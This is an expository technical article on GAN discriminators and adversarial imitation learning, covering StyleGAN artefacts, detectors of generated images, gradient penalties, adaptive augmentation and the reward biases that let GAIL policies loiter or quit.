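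When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation step, the droplets disappeared. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the original generator failed to produce a droplet, and the image was severely corrupted. These failures suggest that the droplets may have persisted even though the discriminator penalised them, because the generator had come to depend on them and could not gradually reduce them without spoiling the rest of the image. If so, a better discriminator would not have removed them.

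The final fix, part of a redesigned model called StyleGAN2, rescales the weights of each generator layer instead of the feature maps, and did not rely on a better discriminator. StyleGAN2 adjusts the weights for each image, then divides the adjusted weights w′ by √(Σw′²), the size their output would have for typical inputs. This divisor doesn't depend on the actual contents of the feature map, so a spike no longer changes the scale of everything else.

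The fix removed a defect from most of the images but hardly changed the standard quality score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which went from 4.40 to 4.39 for faces. FID compares real and generated images using features from an image classifier, and lower is better. Karras and colleagues also show two cat generators with the same FID of 8.53, although one produces cat-shaped animals more often. They suspect that the classifier responds more to texture than to shape. A second learned evaluator can therefore miss a flaw even when the generator was not trained against it.

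### Training a new classifier on the finished images

Researchers can also look for flaws by training a new classifier after the generator is finished. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this with images from one type of GAN, ProGAN. They collected 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by 20 ProGAN models, each trained on a different category of object. They trained a standard image classifier to tell the two groups apart, blurring and compressing some images at random so that the classifier would not depend on the most fragile details.

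They tested the classifier on 11 kinds of generator, ten of which were not in its training data. They measured average precision, which is 100 if the classifier ranks every generated image as more likely to be fake than every real one, and about 50 if it guesses at random. One version of the classifier scored 99.6 on StyleGAN, 93.5 on CycleGAN and 84.5 on BigGAN, and averaged 92.6 over all 11. It also scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2, so removing the droplets had not made the images hard to detect.

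This doesn't prove that the GANs had fooled their own discriminators. Wang and colleagues note that GAN training stops before the generator can fully fool the discriminator, so the original discriminators might still have distinguished many of the images from real ones. The classifier also scored above 98 on two generators trained without a discriminator, so some of the shared traces must come from the way convolutional networks build images, whatever the training objective.

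*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) gives more direct evidence that discriminators miss certain differences. It used a discriminator's gradients to adjust an image's pixels, with no generator involved. This corrected strong fine patterns but worked poorly on faint ones. Fine detail in natural photographs is usually faint, like the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), however, reports that discriminators are sensitive to fine detail and even use it as a shortcut. The two findings could both be right if discriminators respond to fine detail when it is strong and miss it when it is faint.

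Schwarz and colleagues also trained a very simple classifier whose only input is a curve fitted to the strength of an image's finest detail. It separated StyleGAN2's images from real ones with 92% accuracy for cats, 92% for dogs and 99% for faces. They then trained StyleGAN2 further with a second discriminator that receives this kind of information. The classifier's accuracy fell to 80%, 66% and 94%, so the second discriminator reduced the difference but did not remove it. For dogs, where it helped most, FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1.

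Wang and colleagues were right to qualify their title with "for now". In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier classifier on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. As originally released, it recognised only 9.4% of the generated images, and its overall accuracy was 52.8%, barely better than guessing. After retraining on 12,660 of the new images, half of them real, its accuracy rose to 84.8% on other images from the same generators, but was only 66% and 68% on two other recent collections.

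Some newer detectors cope better with unfamiliar generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five of them on 14 generators released after December 2024. Their average chance of scoring a generated image as more suspicious than a real one ranged from 82.5% to 93.4%. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found that existing detectors failed on AI-made scientific figures, but the best detector trained on such figures averaged 95.58% accuracy. So a frozen detector can become outdated even if nobody trains a generator against it, because new generators leave different traces.

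### Differences that do not matter

A classifier's accuracy on new images gives a lower bound on how much the real and generated distributions differ. If it correctly labels a fraction a of an even mix of real and generated images, at least 2a − 1 of the generator's probability would have to move to match the real distribution. The retrained classifier's 84.8% accuracy puts that minimum at about 70%, so a generator can finish training and still be far from matching the data. But this calculation counts every difference between the image files, including those unrelated to what the images show.

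Detectors can mistake file compression for a sign that an image is real. In GenImage, a widely used test collection, the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are uncompressed. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on part of this collection and tested it on real photographs of faces that had never been compressed. It labelled 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Since all these photographs were real, compression could not have erased any generator's traces, so the detector must have learned to associate compression with real photographs. Grommelt and colleagues list a similar imbalance in Wang and colleagues' data, though the random compression during training should have reduced its effect. Ding and colleagues saved all their images as JPEG files, so file format alone cannot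 explain their result.

Image size can also distinguish real images from generated ones. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) found that every real image in the Chameleon benchmark is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program could pass this test by checking width alone.

Even a genuine trace of the generator may be irrelevant to image quality. Many current generators produce their final image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that one detector labelled 91% of real photographs as fake after an autoencoder had compressed and rebuilt them. Such traces are also fragile. Pandey trained detectors to recognise them, but the detection rate fell by 19 to 27 percentage points when images were resized once and saved again as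 JPEGs.

Removing a difference and checking what else changes can show whether it matters. Removing the faint texture from CycleGAN's maps ruined the reconstructions, which showed that the system had not met its cycle-consistency loss in the intended way. Reducing the difference in fine detail between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones did not improve FID, which rose from 2.8 to 3.1 (lower is better).

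For language models, a new classifier that separates a policy's answers from human ones would have the same weakness, since it might rely on punctuation or a few words the policy uses often. New human comparisons of the policy's answers are more informative because they record which answer people prefer.

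## Discriminators that memorise their training images

A discriminator can reach perfect training accuracy by memorising its training photographs and rejecting every other image, including real photographs outside the training set. The generator can learn nothing useful from such a discriminator, because everything it produces is penalised. CycleGAN's map discriminator failed in the opposite way, by letting through a texture that it should have penalised.

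Researchers first treated this as a gradient problem and found several ways to limit how steeply a discriminator's score can change. Training became far more stable, but discriminators still memorised their training images.

### A perfect discriminator gives no gradient

In practice, generators learned less from discriminators that had trained for longer, even though a better discriminator should in theory give a better training signal because its score is closer to the true density ratio. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained why the generators learned less.

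A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can vary its images in at most 100 independent ways, so its outputs form a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Photographs probably lie on a thin sheet too. Two curves in a plane may cross at a few points but almost never run along each other, and two thin sheets likewise share almost nothing. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that some discriminator then gives a score of one to practically every real image and zero to practically every generated one. Its score is flat around nearly all of them, so it has no slope for the generator to follow. If the actual discriminator differs from this perfect one by less than ε, in both score and slope, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

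M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its weights.

To test this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generator's images already looked good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew instead, but it became so noisy that following it made the images worse.

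A limited training set makes perfect accuracy even easier to reach. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that, with probability one, a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones share no images, even if the generator is perfect. A discriminator that trains on the two sets for long enough can therefore learn to separate them, so its accuracy on those images is no evidence that the generator is bad.

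### Limiting how steeply the score can change

Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding random noise to both real and generated images, which thickens the two sheets until they overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the quantity that the generator minimises to the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that the generated samples would have to move to match the data. Suppose the data lie on a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces a parallel line at position θ. The Wasserstein distance is then |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator's line approaches the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original game minimises, is log 2 for every θ except 0, so moving the line closer brings no improvement until the two coincide.

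A network called a critic estimates this distance. Its score f can be any number, not just a probability:

W(p, q) = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_gen[f(x)], where |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

The condition, known as 1-Lipschitz, limits the slope of the score to a magnitude of 1. If θ is positive, one optimal critic scores each point as minus its horizontal position. This score averages 0 on the data and −θ on the generated samples, and its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere, so the generator always has a clear direction to move in. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training the critic as far as possible before each generator update.

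If that critic were frozen, the generator could still overshoot position 0 and continue to −1, −2 and beyond, because a limit on the slope slows the score's rise but does not stop it.

To enforce the limit, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they themselves called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushes the critic towards very simple functions. They replaced it with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

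10 · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the pixels. Of 200 randomly chosen network designs, 189 reached an Inception Score above 5 when trained with the penalty, compared with 42 when trained with the standard loss.

The Wasserstein distance itself may explain little of the improvement. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) reports that successful critics approximate that distance poorly, and attributes part of the improvement to controlling the critic's slope.

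A target slope of 1 also causes trouble once the generator is correct, because the critic keeps pushing it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with a two-parameter GAN. All the data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line, D(x) = ψx. Training should end with both parameters at zero. But the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator out the other side. The slope then reverses, and the cycle repeats. With infinitely small updates, θ² + ψ² never changes, so the two parameters circle the solution forever. The Wasserstein GAN, with either clipping or the gradient penalty, doesn't settle either if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per round.

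Mescheder and colleagues proposed a penalty that pulls the slope on real images towards zero:

R1 = (γ/2) · E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

In the two-parameter GAN, R1 equals γψ²/2 and acts like friction, so training converges to the solution instead of circling it. R2 is the same penalty on generated images. "Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" proves that training with either penalty converges for GANs in general, but only from a starting point close to the solution and with small enough updates. The generator must also be able to reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from it. The paper leaves the effect of a finite training set to future work, so its theorem doesn't show that either penalty prevents memorisation.

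These penalties act only at the points where the training program measures the gradient. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limits the slope everywhere. It replaces each weight matrix W in the discriminator with

W / σ(W)

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W, the most by which W can lengthen any vector. No layer can then magnify the difference between two inputs, so with the usual activation functions the slope of the whole network is at most 1. If a matrix stretches vectors by 4, 2 and 1 in three directions, normalisation reduces these factors to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the discriminator can still use all three. Clipping tends to leave a matrix that responds to very few directions. Miyato and colleagues argue that a generator trained against such a discriminator matches the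 data only in a few features.

### StyleGAN2 with too few faces

A discriminator can still memorise its training images when a gradient penalty keeps its slope gentle. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained one with this penalty on only 1,000 handwritten digits, its estimate of the distance between real and generated digits rose on the training digits but fell on held-out ones.

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in StyleGAN2, which already uses the R1 penalty. They trained it on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces and measured FID against the full collection. Every run began the same way, but FID eventually stopped improving and began to rise. This happened sooner with smaller subsets.

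Early in training, the discriminator's scores for real and generated faces overlapped. They then drifted apart, and FID began to worsen once little overlap remained. The scores of held-out faces, which were real photographs from the same collection, drifted towards those of the generated faces, so the scores no longer measured realism. The discriminator's gradients eventually depended on only a handful of features, so the generator could produce images that matched those features but otherwise made no sense.

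Karras and colleagues tried shrinking the discriminator, which gives it less capacity to memorise, but this generally made the results worse and did not prevent overfitting. They also tried spectral normalisation and the penalty from Gulrajani and colleagues, and both did significantly worse than the method they eventually adopted, which changes the images instead of the discriminator.

### Augmentation and how it leaks

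Developers of image classifiers usually reduce overfitting with augmentation. They rotate, shift or recolour the training images at random, so the network rarely receives the same image twice. In a GAN, adding rotated faces to the real images has an unwanted effect, because the generator learns to make rotated faces.

Karras and colleagues therefore augment the generated images too, when training both the discriminator and the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou had given similar advice about noise. If the discriminator trains on noisy images but scores clean ones during the generator's updates, the generator can exploit errors that don't affect the discriminator's training loss.

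A discriminator can teach a generator to make upright faces even when most of the images it receives are rotated. Suppose each real and generated image has a probability p of being rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. With p = 0.8, 40% of upright faces stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other positions. If a generator made only upside-down faces, 40% of its images would be upside down after augmentation, compared with 20% of the real ones, and the discriminator could detect the difference. With p = 1, both sets would have 25% in every position. The generator could then make faces in any orientation without penalty, and the augmentation would have leaked into its images.

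In general, an augmentation must be invertible for whole distributions but need not be for single images. Turning 90% of images black satisfies this rule, because the original distribution can still be recovered from the remaining images. Karras and colleagues found that generated faces were always upright when the augmentation probability p stayed below about 0.85, and they took 0.8 as a safe limit for augmentations in general.

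An earlier method, balanced consistency regularisation, breaks this rule. It trains the discriminator to give an image the same score before and after augmentation, so the discriminator cannot penalise the generator for producing images that look augmented. When the augmentation consisted of small shifts, the generator produced randomly shifted faces, and the average of 10,000 of them was visibly blurred. Developers of reward models face the same trade-off, because a reward model that ignores length cannot be gamed with padding but also gives a policy no reason to be brief.

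The best strength of augmentation depends on the amount of data. Strong augmentation helped most with 2,000 faces, but every kind did harm with 140,000 (the full collection and its mirror images). The best strength also changes during training, so adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) adjusts p according to how much the discriminator is overfitting. One way to measure this uses held-out images:

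r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated])

The result, r_v, is 0 if held-out images score like training images and 1 if they score like generated ones. If the average scores are 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, r_v is 0.75.

Holding images back is costly when there are few to begin with, so Karras and colleagues also tried a measure that needs only the training images:

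r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

r_t is 0 if half the training images have positive scores and 1 if they all do. ADA starts with p at 0. After every four batches, it raises p slightly if r_t is above 0.6, meaning more than 80% of the training images score as real, and lowers p if r_t is below that. Adjusting p with either measure gave better results than the best fixed p.

The table gives results for five small collections. FID is unreliable with so few real images, so the table also includes the kernel inception distance (KID), a similar measure that small samples do not bias. Lower is better for both.

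| Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA | KID × 1,000 without ADA | KID × 1,000 with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,336 faces from museum artworks | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| 1,944 images of breast tissue | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| 5,153 cats | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 4,739 dogs | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| 4,738 wild animals | 3.48 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

ADA also cut FID from 6.96 to 3.49 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny images in ten categories. Researchers had used CIFAR-10 for years without regarding it as small, but discriminator overfitting had apparently been making their results worse. With only 2,000 faces, however, ADA raised p beyond the safe limit, and FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5.

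### What R3GAN kept and what it dropped

Huang and colleagues trained the discriminator of R3GAN, the GAN that recovered all 1,000 digit combinations, with the paired loss described earlier and both the R1 and R2 penalties. The loss builds on *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). They proved that training with the paired loss alone does not always converge, but that adding either penalty makes it converge under much the same conditions as in Mescheder and colleagues' theorem, including that training starts close to the solution.

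Training from a random start needed both penalties. With R1 alone, training on the stacked digits soon broke down, whether or not the loss was paired, and the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. R1 flattens the discriminator's score only around real images, so a powerful discriminator's score can still change abruptly elsewhere. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies that attributed such explosions to memorised real images. They suggest that using both penalties may also reduce overfitting, because the gradients on real and generated images become less alike when a discriminator begins to overfit.

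They then removed ten features from StyleGAN2 and rebuilt it in steps, measuring FID on faces after short training runs.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Ten features removed | 12.46 |
| Paired loss with both penalties | 11.65 |
| Modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| Wider layers with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The discarded features include a statistic that lets the discriminator compare samples within a batch, random noise inside the generator, and the weight rescaling that removed droplet-shaped artefacts from StyleGAN's images. R3GAN does not need the rescaling because it has no normalisation layers.

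In Huang and colleagues' experiment, removing these features worsened the score by almost five points. The new loss recovered less than one of those points and the new networks recovered the rest, so the loss contributed less than they imply when they present the features as tricks that a better loss makes unnecessary. The loss may still have been essential, since they credit it with making training stable enough to change the networks. ADA was not among the ten features, so the experiment doesn't show that GANs can be trained on small collections without it.

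Huang and colleagues have not tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image tasks. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) used R3GAN's loss and penalties outside image generation, in a GAN that takes an agent's state and action as input, but only after trying several strengths and schedules for the penalties.

### Smooth scores and irrelevant features

Comparing scores on training and held-out photographs revealed memorisation in StyleGAN2's discriminator, but it would not reveal that a discriminator relies on an irrelevant feature. On a collection like GenImage, a discriminator that detects JPEG compression would score held-out photographs the same as its training photographs, so r_v would be 0.

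Limiting the critic's slope does not solve this either. The limit applies to pixel distance, and *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* points out that pixel distance does not measure what people perceive. In a 256-by-256 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a faint texture that shifts every value by one level out of 256 can change a 1-Lipschitz critic's score by at most 1.7. Turning a ten-by-ten-pixel black square white can change the score by up to 17, whether or not the square matters. The limit would even make it harder for a critic to penalise a texture like the one in CycleGAN's maps.

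## Simulated bodies trained by GAIL: when the form of the reward misleads

The discriminator of an image GAN scores each image once, but in adversarial imitation learning the discriminator scores a simulated robot at every step, and the policy learns to raise the total. That total depends on how good each step is and on how many steps an episode (one run of the simulation) lasts. A policy can therefore raise its total by prolonging an episode or ending it early, even if the discriminator can tell good steps from bad ones.

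### How GAIL works

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small errors then carry the policy into situations that the expert never encountered, where it makes larger ones. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, addressed this by letting the policy act during training and comparing both its actions and the situations it reaches with the expert's. GAIL repeats four steps:

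1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the training program records each situation s and action a.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating these pairs from the expert's. D(s, a) is its estimate that a pair came from the expert.
3. The program gives each of the policy's pairs a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. A policy-gradient update makes actions that led to high total rewards more likely.

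The update in the last step also limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, so that a noisy estimate cannot change the policy much. This limit applies to each update separately, so the policy can still move any distance over many updates. The KL penalty for language models instead measures distance from a fixed reference model.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. Each task has a built-in reward, which they used to train the expert and to measure the results but hid from GAIL. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows the true scores for six of the tasks, each at the smallest number of demonstrations tested.

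| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (an arm) | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

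GAIL matched the expert on three of these tasks. On Reacher, where the arm has to touch a target, it did worse on average than random movement, though with 11 demonstrations it matched behavioural cloning. It also needed a lot of simulation, with 25 million steps for most of the walking robots and 75 million for the humanoid.

### Loitering and quitting

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that part of GAIL's success came from its reward formula. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive for every D, and the policy receives none after an episode ends. Every extra step therefore raises the policy's total reward, however low the discriminator scores it. The alternative log D is always negative, so every extra step lowers the total reward.

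A third formula comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the single-step successor to Finn and colleagues' method. The reward is the discriminator's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

Suppose an expert finishes a task in 10 steps, and the discriminator gives D = 0.5 to expert-like steps and D = 0.1 to aimless ones. Without discounting, which would make later rewards count for less, the total rewards are as follows.

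| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aimless steps | 10.5 | −230.3 | −219.7 |
| Finishing in 10 expert-like steps | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| Ending after one aimless step | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The first formula rewards loitering more than finishing, while the second rewards quitting more than finishing, and a robot can often quit simply by falling over. Every column uses the same discriminator, which scores the expert-like steps higher.

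The log-odds rank the three behaviours correctly, but they can still mislead an untrained policy, which cannot yet produce expert-like steps. If all its steps have D = 0.1, ten steps give a total reward of −22 and one step gives −2.2, so the policy may learn to cut episodes short before it learns the task.

Retraining the discriminator does not remove the incentive to loiter. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to a goal, while the policy goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator gives the backward step D = 0 and so the lowest possible reward, 0. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the policy's and the expert's steps, so it has D = 0.5 and earns 0.69 each time. The final step has D = 2/3 and earns 1.10. The detour brings the total to 2.48, compared with 1.79 for the direct route. If the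 policy makes more detours, half its steps still go from 1 to 2, so retraining leaves D at 0.5 for that step and every further detour adds 0.69. In the earlier example of types A and B, by contrast, retraining removed B's advantage once the generator made enough of it.

The bias can also make a useless discriminator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every input, which gives a reward of 0.69 per step, and trained a policy for Hopper, where the episode ends if the robot falls. Without any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000, which is roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning scored. High scores on such a task are therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the discriminator.

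### A reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by giving the discriminator something to score after an episode ends. They add an artificial "absorbing" state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. Both the demonstrations and the policy's recordings include this state, so the discriminator learns whether ending at that point resembles the expert's behaviour.

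Suppose we count 100 steps for every behaviour in the example above, and D is 0.5 in the absorbing state. With −log(1 − D), the total reward for finishing is now 69.3, because the reward continues for the remaining 90 steps, while the total for loitering is still 10.5. With log D, the total is −69.3 for finishing and −70.9 for quitting. Finishing comes first under both formulas. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state is rare in the demonstrations, and the discriminator learns to give it a low score.

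Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People provided 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely, but with the full method it learned quickly. The full method also stores the experience of all earlier policies and trains both networks on it, which reduced the number of simulator steps about tenfold. Its discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of past and present policies. In theory this requires a correction, but they found that training worked well without one.

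### Limiting the information a discriminator can use

As with image GANs, a discriminator can also become too accurate to be useful. A policy-gradient update needs differences between rewards, though not the slope of the discriminator's score. If D is close to zero for everything the policy does, the reward −log(1 − D) is too, so the rewards barely differ.

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much information the discriminator receives. An encoder turns each input x into a random code z, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on x. The discriminator scores only the code. Training requires that

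E[KL(E(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))] ≤ I_c

where E(z | x) is the distribution of codes for x, N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on x, and I_c is the limit. Perfect separation of two equally common classes takes one bit of information, so a smaller limit rules it out. Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5 for imitation. A penalty weight rises when the encoder exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below, much as adaptive augmentation responds to overfitting in StyleGAN2.

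Simply adding noise is less reliable, because a network can amplify its features until the noise hardly matters. The bottleneck penalises that amplification.

The method, called VAIL when applied to imitation, trained a simulated humanoid to copy motion-capture recordings, using one demonstration per skill. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
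|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with noisy inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Combining the bottleneck with the gradient penalty worked best on four of the five skills and beat a hand-written reward on two of them. VAIL also learned a running motion from a video clip of a simulated character, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences both failed.

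In another experiment, they used AIRL to learn a reward from an expert in a maze, then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy in a mirror image of the maze. In the harder of two mazes, where an expert scores 153, the new policy scored about zero without the bottleneck, whether or not they used a gradient penalty. With the bottleneck alone it scored 74 on average, though results varied widely between runs, and with the bottleneck and the gradient penalty together it scored 157. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother reward function. A reward that had guided the original policy while being updated alongside it was not necessarily good enough to train another policy from scratch after it was frozen.

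### Half a million trained agents

Each of these comparisons changed only a few settings. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 settings together and trained over 500,000 agents. Five of their ten tasks used walking or running robots, and the other five used a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations by a trained policy and one with human demonstrations. For each setting, they estimated the performance a developer could expect after trying about 13 random combinations of the others.

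The results confirmed the reward bias. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer. This advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added, which Orsini and colleagues took as a sign that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than imitation. With absorbing states, the AIRL formula did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, and log D did only slightly worse.

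The study's most surprising result about regularisers, the methods that restrain a discriminator, was that the choice between them mattered little. Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties were slightly behind, level with two standard methods for training ordinary classifiers, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) and weight decay (which pulls its weights towards zero). The four easiest walking tasks needed no regulariser, while the humanoid and the hand benefited from one. The study did not include the variational bottleneck.

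Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. This is nearly the opposite of the advice for Wasserstein GANs, which was to train the critic as far as possible before each generator update. A discriminator that learns this slowly is partway between a frozen evaluator and one fully co-trained with the policy.

Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a behavioural-cloning policy usually helped very little, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The policy soon deteriorated, because the discriminator and the network that predicts future rewards both started from random weights. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes pretraining the reward as well, and proves that this can reduce the gap between the policy and the expert.

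Human demonstrations changed several of the conclusions:

- Regularisers mattered more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better, which suggests that human quirks are easier to overfit.
- Hiding the actions from the discriminator improved results, whereas on most tasks with synthetic demonstrations it made them worse.
- The original GAIL formula, −log(1 − D), overtook the AIRL formula.

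The human demonstrators could stop when they considered the task complete, but the policy had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it could not match them perfectly. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is why the best formula changed. With an optimal discriminator, the AIRL formula minimises a KL divergence that becomes infinite if the policy does anything the expert never does. The GAIL formula minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2. The evidence on human data comes from only two tasks, and some of the hammer demonstrations probably failed, but it is still a reason for caution about methods tested only on demonstrations by other policies.

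### What recent methods keep and change

Developers still correct the sign of the reward for particular tasks, sometimes in opposite directions. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) used AIRL to train simulated cars, and each car's episode ends when it crashes or leaves the road. The discriminator can usually recognise simulated driving, so the average reward is negative and cars may learn to crash early to avoid further penalties. A better discriminator makes this worse because it gives the cars lower rewards.

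An earlier version of the system added 5 to every reward. The new version adjusts the added amount during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. In the older driving model, this change lowered the rate of collisions between vehicles from 1.09% to 0.67% on one data set. On the other, the collision rate fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the average error in a car's final position rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres. Adding a constant to every reward changes which policy is best here because episodes vary in length. The best target was 9 on one data set and 33 on the other, so developers still have to tune the target.

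In object-handling tasks, success ends the episode, so a robot that earns a positive reward at every step learns never to finish. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a remedy that caps the reward and subtracts its maximum, so that every step is penalized. The same remedy would encourage simulated cars to crash, because a crash ends the episode and stops the penalties. Kostrikov and colleagues had introduced absorbing states so that developers would not have to choose the reward's sign for each task.

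Other researchers have changed the formula itself. As D approaches 1, −log(1 − D) grows without limit, reaching 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999. An overconfident discriminator can therefore give a poor step an enormous reward, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that clips the reward to prevent this. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose and combine formulas, and tested 200 of them by training policies on a simple version of *Space Invaders*. With x for the log-odds, the winner was

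r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and almost vanishes for poor steps. In the earlier example, 100 aimless steps earn 0.12 and finishing earns 2.5, so loitering no longer earns more than finishing. But the reward is still positive, and in the example with places 1 and 2, each detour adds 0.25. The formula did better than its predecessors on most measures, on other small games and on simulated robots. The robot episodes all lasted exactly 1,000 steps, which removes the incentive to loiter or quit.

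Chirra and colleagues kept the gradient penalty as their standard regulariser. When they tried others on three small games, spectral normalisation cut GAIL's average score from 0.85 to 0.32, where 1 is the expert's score. Orsini and colleagues had found spectral normalisation best on simulated robots, so a ranking of regularisers may not carry over even between two kinds of simulation.

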